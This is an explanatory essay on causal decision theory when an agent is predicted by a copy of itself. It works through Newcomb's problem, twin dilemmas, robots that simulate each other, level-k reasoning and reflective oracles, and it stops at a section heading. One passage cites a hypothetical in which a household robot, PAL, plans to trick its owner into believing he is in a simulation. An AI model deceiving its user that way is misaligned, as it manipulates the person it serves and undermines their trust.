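# Causal decision theory when an agent is predicted by a copy of itself

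## What does it mean to be predicted by a copy of yourself?

Causal decision theory says that a rational agent should take the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed the probabilities of everything the act does not cause. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in response to a puzzle about a person whose choice someone has already predicted. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, says that an agent should take the act that would be the best news. The two theories usually agree, but they can recommend different acts when something matches the agent's choice without being caused by it. The match is closest when that something is a copy, meaning a second system that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs and so makes the same choice.

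Two identical robots face two corridors, A and B, each wide enough for one robot. Both do best if they split up, and jamming in A is less bad than jamming in B. Each robot treats the other's choice as a fact it cannot influence, so a robot that expects the other in A heads for B. The other robot runs the same program and expects the same thing, so it heads for B too, and they jam in the worse corridor. Had both expected B, they would have jammed in A. Each robot's choice is the best response to its expectation, but the expectation is wrong either way. Further reasoning, in which each robot models the other's model of it, only switches the answer back and forth between A and B.

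### The two formulas

David Lewis gave the version of the theory that is easiest to work with, in *Causal decision theory* (1981). His building block is the dependency hypothesis, K: a full statement of how the things an agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what he does now. The agent rarely knows which hypothesis is true, so he spreads his probability over them. The value of an act a is then

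U(a) = Σ P(K) · u(a, K), summed over all hypotheses K,

where u(a, K) is how good things would be if he did a and K were true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates what the hypotheses are for with a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying can affect whether he passes. Suppose passing has a utility of 100 and studying reduces utility by 10. The student gives probability 0.3 to passing whether or not he studies, 0.2 to failing whether or not he studies, and 0.5 to passing only if he studies. The expected utility of studying is then (0.3 + 0.5) × 100 − 10 = 70, and that of not studying is 0.3 × 100 = 30.

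The evidential formula differs in one place:

V(a) = Σ P(K | a) · u(a, K).

Here P(K | a) is the probability of K given that the agent does a. If deciding to study gives the student no evidence about which hypothesis is true, P(K | a) equals P(K) and the two formulas give the same values. But an act can be evidence for something it does not cause. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and sees heads has reason to expect heads next time, though the first toss does not affect the second.

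The letters U and V come from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978). U measures how well an act promotes the agent's goals, and V measures how welcome the news of the act would be. Gibbard and Harper defined U using the probabilities of statements of the form "if I were to do a, then S would happen", an idea Robert Stalnaker had suggested to Lewis in a 1972 letter. The versions agree about the cases below, and Lewis's is the simplest to compute.

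### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box or both. A predictor has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that she would take only that box, and nothing if the forecast was that she would take both.

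| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: both boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the predictor a record of 99 percent accuracy. On the evidential formula, taking one box makes it 99 percent likely that the box is full, and taking both makes it 99 percent likely that the box is empty:

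V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

For the causal formula there are two dependency hypotheses: the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever she does. Let p be her probability that it is full. Since her act does not cause the contents, the same p goes into both lines:

U(one box) = 1,000,000p

U(both boxes) = 1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

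Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of p. Causal decision theorists therefore take both, while evidential decision theorists take one. Philosophers still dispute which of them is right.

The value of p depends on what the agent expects of herself. If q is her probability that she will take one box, then p = 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q). An agent who is sure that she will take both boxes has p = 0.01, and her causal expected values are $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The $11,000 is a fair forecast of what she will get on average. The $10,000 is stranger, because 99 in 100 people who take one box find the million. *Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith 2021) objects that causal decision theory has the agent compare acts by sums she should not expect to receive. A causal decision theorist can answer that the $10,000 is what this agent would get on average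 by leaving the $1,000 behind, given what she now believes about a box whose contents are already settled, and is not a forecast about one-boxers in general.

With these sums, V is higher for taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate, so the formulas can give different answers even when her accuracy is far below 99 percent.

### How a predictor can know

Neither formula has a term for how the predictor achieves her accuracy. She might rely on a track record: if nine in ten people with the agent's background have taken both boxes, she can guess that this agent will too. Such a forecast depends on facts about the agent's past or about similar people, so it doesn't change if the agent has a change of mind while deliberating. Some correlations of this sort involve no forecaster. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Brian Skyrms, an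 imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking is then evidence of lung cancer but doesn't cause it, and nothing models the smoker's reasoning.

A predictor with access to the agent's program can read it instead. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview about games between programs that examine each other's code, the host Daniel Filan recalls a tournament of short JavaScript programs. He thinks crude checks on the text of an opponent's program are better than nothing when little computing power is available. Checking whether the opponent's text is identical to a program's own is crude but very strong. If the texts match and both programs will get the same inputs, they will make the same choice, whatever it is.

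The predictor can instead run the agent. *The simulation epiphany problem*, an online post, describes a household robot that chooses between two routes to a coffee machine by simulating each one. The simulations include the robot's owner, Dave, so that the robot can avoid bumping into him. The robot predicts what Dave would do if he saw it take the longer route by showing this to a simulated Dave and observing what he does.

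This method can go on forever when the other party also predicts by simulation, since every run then contains another run. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* discusses programs that simulate an opponent only with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. With one opponent, the chain of runs eventually ends. But a program with two opponents starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs for each run, which is more than one if ε is below a half, so the process may never stop.

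### What makes something a copy

Two runs of a deterministic program that start in the same state and receive the same inputs always end in the same choice. For their choices to differ, there would have to be a first step at which the runs diverged. But just before that step, both would be in the same state and about to apply the same rule, so they could not diverge. Two exact copies therefore choose alike however long or cleverly they deliberate, because their deliberation is part of the program they both run.

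The argument depends on both robots receiving the same inputs. If one reads "unit 1" on its own casing and the other reads "unit 2", the argument no longer applies, because a program that responds to the number could make them choose differently. Carlsmith considers copies that differ only in the colour of their hats and thinks their choices would very plausibly still be strongly correlated, but that is a judgement about how the agents reason rather than a matter of logic.

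Duplicates who each toss a coin gain nothing by it if they are exact enough, because the coin is one more input they share and both coins must land the same way. This point came up in the discussion under a puzzle about duplicates by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2008). Copies with separate sources of randomness share only their probabilities, so their draws can differ. Language models are often copies in this looser sense, because two instances with the same weights and the same prompt have the same chance of giving each answer. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports on one such model, Kimi K2.6, after training in games against a twin.

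A predictor's model of the agent may also be an imperfect copy. She may work from a mental picture or a page of notes, as Yudkowsky and Soares allow, and miss something. Her forecast might then match the agent's choice only 99 times in 100, and the argument from identical steps would hold only to a degree.

Two copies can make matching choices without either affecting the other. Carlsmith imagines a deterministic AI system and its perfect copy, so far apart that no signal could pass between them before both have chosen. Each has a whiteboard, and whatever one writes, the other writes too. Now suppose two robots run the same program, which chooses corridor A for both, but a cosmic ray flips the first robot's command on its way to the wheels. The first robot goes into corridor B, and the second still goes into A. Changing one robot's movement doesn't change the other's, so the link between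 them isn't causal. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what would follow from just this kind of change.

The copies often agree because somebody wrote one program and installed it twice. The present choice has no effect on that shared origin, which is in the past. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that agreement requires a shared origin. Two working calculators will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, even if humans built one and aliens on the far side of the universe built the other.

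If the copy is exact, the probability that it picks A is 1 given that the agent picks A, and 0 given that the agent picks B. The causal formula instead uses the agent's overall probability that the copy picks A, perhaps 0.6, for both acts.

### Twins and an appointment with Death

The prisoner's dilemma between twins also recurs throughout the literature. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payoffs at $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. These are the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of taking one box and the twin's choice in place of the prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard and Harper noticed this correspondence in 1978 and Lewis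 in 1979. With an exact twin, V is 1,000,000 for cooperating and 1,000 for defecting, while U is again $1,000 higher for defecting.

Gibbard and Harper also supplied *Death in Damascus*, a retelling of a story that Somerset Maugham had used in a play. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow, and flees to Aleppo, where Death had the appointment all along. In the philosophers' version the man knows how Death operates. Death has an appointment book, made up weeks ahead on the basis of highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in. Count survival as 1 and death as 0:

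| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

If the book is right 99 percent of the time for either city, V is 0.01 for both acts. On the causal formula, the value of going to Aleppo is the probability that the book names Damascus, which falls as the man becomes more confident that he will go to Aleppo.

### Three patterns of payoffs

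One line of algebra sorts all these cases. Call the options A and B, and let p now be the agent's probability that the other party (a copy, or a predictor's forecast) comes out as A. Write u(A, B) for the agent's payoff when she picks A and the other comes out as B. Then

U(A) − U(B) = p · [u(A, A) − u(B, A)] + (1 − p) · [u(A, B) − u(B, B)].

Each bracket compares the agent's two acts with the other party's choice held fixed, and the signs of the brackets determine what kind of problem to expect.

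When both brackets have the same sign, one option is better on the causal formula for every value of p. This is true in Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma. Exact twins who follow the formula's recommendation collect $1,000 each.

If the first bracket is positive and the second negative, the players want to match. For example, suppose two copies each press a button marked "high" or "low". They get 10 each if both press high, 1 each if both press low, and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the other presses high, pressing high is worth 10p and pressing low is worth 1 − p, so low is better whenever p is below 1/11. Copies always press the same button, but if both start out confident that the other will press low, they will both press low, confirming their belief and getting 1 each rather than 10.

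When the signs are reversed, the agent wants to differ from its copy. If both players are in this position, as the two robots are, game theorists call it an anti-coordination game. Suppose each robot gets 3 points if they take different corridors, 1 if they jam in A and 0 if they jam in B. The brackets are 1 − 3 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3, so the advantage of A is 3 − 5p. Corridor A is better when p is below 3/5 and B is better when it is above, so growing confidence in either corridor eventually favours the other. The man in Damascus is in the same position, except that his opponent is trying to match him. Exact copies with nothing to tell them apart always take the same corridor, so the robots never get the 3 points if they are such copies.

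## What happens when the agent simulates its copy, which simulates the agent?

The two robots in the corridors come from a comment under *The simulation epiphany problem*. The commenter ranked the outcomes but gave no numbers. Payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 fit the ranking as well as 3, 1 and 0 do, and using 2, 1 and 0 makes the arithmetic shorter.

| | Other takes A | Other takes B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | 1 | 2 |
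| Take B | 2 | 0 |

Each robot predicts the other by running a model of it. That model contains a model of the first robot, which contains a further model of the second, and so on until the approximations are too crude to be useful. At that depth, the robot assumes a default choice instead of predicting one, then reasons back up through the models from there.

### Five simulation layers

A short program captures the procedure:

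```
choose(k):
    if k = 0:
        return default
    other = choose(k - 1)
    return best_response(other)

best_response(other):
    if other = A: return B
    if other = B: return A
```

The number k is how many simulation layers the robot can run. The function best_response applies causal decision theory. It returns B if the other robot is in A (2 points rather than 1), and A if the other robot is in B (2 points rather than 0).

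The results for the first five layers depend on the default as follows. Each robot gets the points listed when both have that depth.

| Layers | Choice, default A | Points each | Choice, default B | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| 1 | B | 0 | A | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | A | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | B | 0 |
| 5 | B | 0 | A | 1 |

Identical robots have the same depth and the same default, so they always collide. They collide in the default corridor if the depth is even and in the other corridor if it is odd. The robot expects 2 points at every layer above the bottom but never gets them.

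Extra computing power therefore doesn't reliably help the robots. Suppose the default is A and an engineer upgrades both robots from four layers to five. They used to jam in A and score 1 point each, but now they jam in B and score nothing. Adding a sixth layer puts them back in A. A robot with 1,001 layers makes the same choice as a robot with one layer, but does a thousand times the work.

The pattern depends only on the order of the payoffs, not their sizes. If jamming in A were worth 1.99 points instead of 1, it would be almost as good as passing freely. A robot certain that the other will take A would still head for B, to gain a hundredth of a point. The other robot would do the same, and both would lose the 1.99 points they would have got by jamming in A.

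### Why the prediction is always one layer short

A robot with depth n predicts the other's choice by running choose(n − 1). But the other robot also has depth n, so it runs choose(n). Since the choices alternate from layer to layer, the prediction is wrong every time.

The robot cannot fix this by running choose(n) instead. Responding to the result would take one more step, so its own depth would be n + 1, and so would the other robot's, since both run the same program. A robot that finishes simulating its opponent and then responds is always one step deeper than the opponent it simulated, so adding layers to both robots does not close the gap.

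Robots of unequal depth can do better. With default A, a robot of depth 3 chooses B and a robot of depth 4 chooses A, so they pass freely and get 2 points each. The deeper robot models its opponent correctly. The shallower one wrongly models its opponent as having depth 2, but this does no harm because robots of depth 2 and depth 4 make the same choice. If the two robots have depths 2 and 4, both choose A and collide. In general, two robots avoid each other if their depths differ by an odd number and collide if the difference is even, including zero. Robots with different depths are not exact copies, because their choices depend on the input k.

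The commenter attributed the problem to how a robot imagines its options. When the robot considers a route it won't take, it can let the other party's prediction change to match the route, or it can keep the prediction fixed and let it become false. Either way, it discards something it knew. Causal decision theory keeps the prediction fixed, so even a robot that knows it will be predicted correctly evaluates some of its options as if the prediction were wrong. The commenter concluded that causal decision theory in general doesn't work when the agent is being predicted. The robot case doesn't support such a broad conclusion, since the same layered procedure produces correct predictions in some other games.

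The false belief about depth also comes from the prediction method, not the causal formula, which works with any probability for the other agent's choice. A robot could start from a less definite belief.

### Starting from a probability

Let p be the robot's probability that the other takes A. Then

U(A) = 1p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p

U(B) = 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p

The two are equal when 2 − p = 2p, which gives p = 2/3. This is the game's balancing credence. The robot prefers A below 2/3 and B above it. With general payoffs of d for separate corridors, a for both in A and b for both in B, the balancing credence is (d − b)/(2d − a − b). The earlier payoffs of d = 3, a = 1 and b = 0 therefore gave 3/5.

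Suppose the deepest layer assumes that the other takes A with probability 0.6. The layer above prefers A and takes it with certainty. The next layer up is then certain that the other takes A, so it takes B, and the choices keep alternating from there. Starting at 0.66 leads to A, B, A, B and so on, while starting at 0.67 leads to B, A, B, A. The initial uncertainty disappears after one step because the best response is a definite choice whenever one option is even slightly better.

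Only a starting belief of exactly 2/3 can remain unchanged at the next layer, because either corridor, or any mixture of the two, is then a best response. Even with that belief, a rule that breaks ties in favour of A would make the robots alternate between corridors again.

One way to soften the jumps is to let each layer respond smoothly. Instead of always taking the better corridor, the robot takes A with probability

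P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(U(A) − U(B)))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(2 − 3p))).

This is the logistic function. The number λ is the precision of the response. At λ = 0 the robot ignores the payoffs and chooses each corridor half the time, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches a strict best response. Each layer now passes a probability up to the next. Starting from certainty that the other takes A, the probabilities of taking A run as follows:

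| Layer | Precision 1 | Precision 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

At precision 1, the swings get smaller and the layers settle near 0.57, but at precision 5 the layers keep swinging between almost never and almost always.

Whether the layers settle or swing depends on the function's slope at its resting point, where output equals input. Near that point, a small error in one layer's probability produces an error −3λp(1 − p) times as large in the next. For λ = 1, the resting point is about 0.57 and the multiplier is about −0.73, so each layer reverses the error and shrinks it by roughly a quarter. For λ = 5, the resting point is about 0.63 and the multiplier is about −3.5, so errors grow. A start at 0.65 is only 0.02 away, but the following layers give 0.56, 0.83, 0.08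 and then nearly 1. The layers stop settling and begin to swing when the precision λ reaches about 1.4.

At precision 1, the robots end up with an accurate belief, provided that they have separate sources of randomness. But they get it by sometimes departing from causal decision theory. When the other takes A with probability 0.57, A is worth 1.43 points and B 1.14, yet the robot takes B 43 percent of the time. As λ rises, the robot makes fewer such mistakes, but once λ is high enough, the oscillation returns. Game theorists call the state at precision 1 a quantal response equilibrium, in which everyone responds noisily and has accurate beliefs about the noise. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, point out that this equilibrium keeps beliefs accurate but gives up exact best responses. In their own theory of how people play, players best-respond to beliefs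 that can be wrong, as the layered robot does.

### Games in which the layers agree

Suppose the default in the prisoner's dilemma between twins is cooperation. Layer 1 defects, because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. Every later layer defects for the same reason, so the default has no effect above the bottom. Each robot still mistakes its twin for a robot one layer shallower, but from layer 2 upwards its prediction is correct anyway, because robots at both depths defect. The twins get $1,000 each, where mutual cooperation would have paid each of them $1,000,000. A longer or better simulation wouldn't change this result.

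Matching games also settle on one action, but which one depends on what the bottom layer does. When the two copies have buttons marked "high" and "low", a default of low makes low the best response at layer 1 and every later layer. The copies predict each other perfectly but collect only 1 each. A default of high gives them 10 each. If the bottom layer presses at random, the chance of high is one half, well above the balancing credence of 1/11, so layer 1 presses high and every later layer does the same.

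Camerer and colleagues prove a general version of this for their model. Once a thinker at some layer plays her part in a pure equilibrium, meaning a set of definite choices in which no player gains by changing only their own, thinkers at every later layer play it too. Their example is a stag hunt, in which each player chooses H or L. H pays 1 if everyone chooses it and 0 otherwise, while L always pays x. If x is 0.4 and there is one opponent who chooses at random, H pays 0.5 on average, so the first layer picks H and all later layers do the same. With two such opponents, the chance that both choose H is only 0.25, so the first layer and all later layers pick L.

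A guess about people who choose at random therefore determines the outcome, even if the group contains no such people. This has some merit as an account of human behaviour, because larger groups in experiments do end up in the poorer outcome more often. It is less attractive as a way for two copies to decide, since they could work out that neither of them is choosing at random.

In the robot game, unlike the other two cases, every layer chooses differently from the layer below. Whatever a robot chooses, it would want to choose something else after learning that its copy had made the same choice.

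### People who think a few steps ahead

Game theorists use almost the same procedure to describe human players and call it level-k reasoning. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) surveys the evidence. A level-0 player makes a naive choice, usually a random one. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. Most people seem to stop after one to three steps. The model is meant for first encounters, in which players have little or no precedent to go by (*Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, 2025).

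According to *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (2022), Rosemarie Nagel proposed the model in 1995 to explain why players seemed to reason by repeated best response. The standard illustration is a contest in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players average 50, level 1 guesses about 33 and level 2 about 22. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero. Camerer and colleagues report that group averages are typically between 20 and 35 on a first attempt and move close to zero when the same group plays repeatedly. Each extra step of reasoning in this contest brings the guess nearer to the equilibrium, even for a player who thinks further ahead than the others, whereas in the robot game an extra step moves the choice to the opposite corridor.

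Every level-k player believes she is one step ahead of everybody else. According to *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (2019), an agent with a fixed level k may do badly when the other agent's level is not k − 1. Two copies always have the same level, so each is wrong to believe it is one step ahead and may do badly.

Crawford and colleagues analyze a game close to the robots' problem, in which two players each choose whether to enter a market. If only one enters, the entrant gets a, which is greater than 1, and the other player gets 1. If both make the same choice, they get nothing. Against an opponent who chooses at random, entering is worth a/2 on average and staying out is worth 1/2, so a level 1 player enters. Level 2 therefore stays out, level 3 enters and level 4 stays out. Two players whose levels are both odd or both even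 make the same choice and get nothing.

If a fraction v of the population has an odd level, two people drawn at random coordinate with probability 2v(1 − v), which is at most one half, when the population divides evenly. The game also has an equilibrium in which each player enters with probability a/(1 + a) and the two coordinate with probability 2a/(1 + a)². For a = 3, players in this equilibrium coordinate 37.5 percent of the time, while a population with v = 0.6 coordinates 48 percent of the time. People who reason from false beliefs about each other can therefore do better than people whose beliefs are all correct. Crawford and colleagues attribute this to variety in how people reason: a level-2 player who meets a level-1 player predicts her correctly and stays out so that she can enter. They add that this would not work if everybody thought alike. Copies all have the same level, so v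 is either 0 or 1 and they never coordinate.

In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, a player who thinks k steps ahead expects the other players to be a mixture of all the lower levels, in their true proportions, instead of all at level k − 1. One of their reasons for the change is that the simpler assumption produces cycles in entry games, with odd and even levels following opposite rules, while real entry rates change smoothly with the size of the market.

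"A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games" assumes that each player responds to a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. This assumption also stops the oscillation in the robot game, but it doesn't prevent the collision. The paper finds that an average of about 1.5 steps fits many experiments, with the number of steps following a Poisson distribution, so deep thinkers are rare. Suppose the level-0 robots choose at random. A one-step robot then puts the chance that the other robot takes A at 0.5, and takes A. A two-step robot, responding to a mixture of those two kinds, puts it at 0.8 and takes B. A three-step robot puts it at 0.55, below the balancing credence of 2/3, and takes A. Each further level adds so little to the mixture that the chance rises only to about 0.64, so every deeper robot also takes A. Two copies that think three or more steps therefore both take A and get 1 point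 each, though each expected rather more.

A mixed population of such robots takes A about 64 percent of the time, which is close to the 2/3 at which nobody would have a reason to switch. Similarly, in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's entry experiments, people who could not communicate entered in nearly the numbers that equilibrium theory predicts. He wrote that to a psychologist it looked like magic. Camerer and colleagues explain the result by saying that deeper thinkers act as if they had seen the others' choices before moving. When players vary in depth, enough of them are right about this to bring entry close to equilibrium. Two robots of equal depth each act as if the other had moved first, but neither has.

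The obvious correction would be to let a player recognise that others may think exactly as far ahead as she does. Camerer and colleagues considered this but left it out because it fitted five sets of experimental data worse and made the model harder to solve, since it requires finding a consistent set of beliefs and choices at each level. Those are good reasons when the aim is to describe overconfident people. But a robot that has been told it faces a copy of itself would be ignoring that information if it used the model without the correction.

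### Removing the bottom layer

A default choice is arbitrary, so one might want to do without it. The program would then be:

```
choose():
    other = choose()
    return best_response(other)
```

This program never returns an answer, regardless of the payoffs. Its first line runs the program again, and that run must finish its own first line before it can return anything. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply is to defect whatever the twin does, the program waits forever for information it doesn't need. A programmer could avoid the wait in that game by having the program check for an option that is always better before it simulates anyone, but the robot game has no such option.

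The discussion under *The simulation epiphany problem* reaches the same regress with PAL, a household robot, and its owner Dave. PAL might take an unusual route to trick Dave into thinking that he is inside a simulation. It will try this if it predicts that Dave expects no trick, but not if it predicts that he will see through it. In his closing summary, the poster wrote that the reasoning has no end in the limiting case where PAL predicts Dave perfectly. He thought one would have to study imperfect prediction case by case.

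One compromise is for a game-playing program to simulate its opponent only with probability 1 − ε, so that the simulations stop at a random depth instead of a fixed one. Suppose that each robot takes A outright with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other and takes the opposite option. If the robots have independent sources of randomness, the probability p of taking A must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − p), so p = 1/(2 − ε). For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.53, after nine simulations on average. As ε shrinks, p approaches one half, because odd and even depths become equally likely. The robots then choose different options about half the time. But a robot that knew this would always take A instead of following the program, because against an opponent who takes A half the time, A is worth 1.5 points and B is worth 1.

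A cleverer method than simulation would not let the robots predict perfectly either. Suppose a program, Predict, could read any program and always report correctly, in finite time, what that program would do. Then one could write another program, Contrary, that runs Predict on Contrary's own text and does the opposite of what Predict reports. Predict would be wrong about Contrary, so Predict cannot exist. A robot that could predict its copy perfectly would be an instance of Contrary, because its copy's choice is also its own, and the robot always does the opposite of what it predicts.

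In the high-low game, a perfect forecast that the copy will press high leads the agent to press high, which makes the forecast true. A forecast of low would also make itself true. In the prisoner's dilemma, only a forecast of defection comes true, and in the robot game, neither definite forecast does.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) makes the same point with matching pennies, a game in which the first player wins if two coins show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Both players are deterministic machines with unlimited computing power and access to each other's source code. If the first machine plays heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that as well, so it plays tails, and so on. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops, would not help. A machine with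 one can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another machine that has one. The paper cites the economist Ken Binmore, who had concluded that a machine cannot perfectly predict its opponents while also playing the game.

### Oracles that sometimes answer at random

Classical game theory handles matching pennies by letting the players randomise, but it treats players as special objects, specified separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted the other players to be ordinary parts of an agent's environment, so they defined another imaginary device, a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle.

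Each question is whether machine M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probabilities for yes and no. Its answers are independent, even when two machines submit the same question.

Letting the oracle answer randomly when the probabilities are equal avoids the paradox. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the machine returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is less than one half, the machine returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer yes, which contradicts q being less than one half. If q is more than one half, the same argument applies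 in reverse. But if q is exactly one half, the machine returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can meet these conditions for all such questions at once.

They then build a causal decision theorist from it. The agent has two options, 1 and 0, and a model of what would happen if the signal leaving its decision-making component were replaced by either one. The other players sit inside this model, running as they normally do. With utilities scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent describes a machine E that returns 1 with probability

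(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2,

where u(1) and u(0) are the utilities that result from the two options. This probability averages more than one half exactly when option 1 has the higher expected utility. So the agent asks the oracle whether E returns 1 more than half the time, and does 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent then always picks an option with the highest expected utility. It makes a single call to the oracle and simulates nobody, so it always halts.

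In the robot game, let 1 stand for corridor A and halve the points, so that the utilities are 1, 1/2 and 0. If the other robot is in A, then E returns 1 with probability (1/2 − 1 + 1)/2 = 1/4. If the other is in B, the probability is (1 − 0 + 1)/2 = 1. With p as the probability that the other takes A, the total is

p/4 + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p/4,

which exceeds one half when p is less than 2/3. Identical robots ask the identical question, so p is also the probability that the oracle answers yes. If p were below 2/3 the oracle would have to answer yes every time, making p equal to 1. If p were above 2/3 it would have to answer no every time, making p equal to 0. The oracle therefore sends each robot to A with probability 2/3, and the robots neither loop nor alternate.

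Fallenstein and colleagues prove that causal agents who consult a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium of their game, which is a set of strategies, possibly random, in which each is a best response to the others. They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, the only equilibrium is for both to defect, so they get $1,000 each, as they did with layered simulation. The high-low game has three equilibria, in which both press high, both press low, or each presses high with probability 1/11. The oracle's answers determine which one the agents play, as the default choice did before, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer the oracle that leads to 10 points each.

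A full reflective oracle could not be installed on a robot, because if it were an ordinary program, a machine built to contradict it could compute the chances of each answer and act against them. For suitable finite lists of questions, however, Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find the right answers by constructing a game and solving it for an equilibrium. The robots' single question is simple enough to solve by hand, as above. A search for probabilities that are consistent with everyone's best response, including the agent's own, then replaces the endless chain of simulations.

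The robot game has two more equilibria. In both, one robot takes A, the other takes B, and each gets 2 points. An oracle can bring these about only if the robots ask different questions, so it can answer yes to one and no to the other. Robots running the same program on the same inputs ask the same question, and both have the same chance of being sent to A.

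## Why can two identical agents not settle on different choices?

The layered robots failed partly because each wrongly believed that its copy reasoned less deeply than itself. The same problem can arise without simulation or false beliefs. Even if an agent knows that the other party is her exact duplicate, causal decision theory may recommend against whichever act she settles on.

Reed Richter, a philosopher then at the University of California, Irvine, devised a case of this kind in the mid-1980s. Wolfgang Schwarz restates it in *Ah, sh, push it!* (2008) under the name Button. Two people sit in separate rooms, each with a button, and each has ten minutes in which to push it or leave it alone. Both always receive the same amount:

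| | Other pushes | Other doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Push | €10 | €100 |
| Don't push | €100 | −€1,000 |

Schwarz guesses that most people would push, since pushing brings in at least 10 euros and not pushing risks a loss of 1,000.

He then adds that the other person is an atom-for-atom copy of the agent, in a perfect duplicate of her situation, and that the universe is deterministic, so the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. To collect 100 euros each, one would have to push while the other held back, but as with the identical robots, nothing distinguishes them. Even a telephone wouldn't help, because if the line treated both ends alike, each would hear her own words as she spoke them, and both would offer to push or both to hold back.

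That leaves two possible outcomes, a gain of 10 euros each or a loss of 1,000 each. Evidential decision theory compares them and recommends pushing. The earlier version in Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* has the same payoffs as the robots in the corridors. Button has the same structure, but with a much heavier penalty for one of the two ways of matching.

### Where the advice flips

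Let p be the agent's probability that the other person pushes. The causal formula gives

U(push) = 10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 90p

U(don't push) = 100p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,100p − 1,000

The two are equal when 1,190p = 1,100, which gives a credence p of 110/119, or about 0.924. Under the formula, pushing the button is the better choice when p is below this value, and not pushing is better when p is above it.

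| Probability that the other pushes | Value of pushing | Value of not pushing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −1,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | −450 |
| 0.9 | 19 | −10 |
| 0.95 | 14.5 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 10.9 | 89 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

This is sensible advice for someone paired with a stranger. Few people would be more than 92 percent sure of what a stranger will do, so most people should push. But someone with good independent evidence that the stranger is 99 percent likely to push does better on average by holding back.

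With a duplicate, however, p is also the agent's probability that she herself will push. As she decides to push, p rises above 0.924, and by the formula she should hold back. If she then decides to hold back, p falls back below 0.924, and by the formula she should push. When she is certain that she will push, she thinks she would be 90 euros better off holding back, and when she is certain that she will hold back, she thinks she would be 1,100 euros better off pushing.

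The causal formula also counts money that the agent is certain she won't get. At p = 0.9, she gives probability 0.9 to both agents pushing and 0.1 to neither pushing, so her expected winnings are 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 euros. Yet the formula values pushing at 19 euros and not pushing at −10. Both values are higher than −91 because they include some chance of the 100-euro prize, which she is certain neither agent will get.

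### A small miracle in one brain

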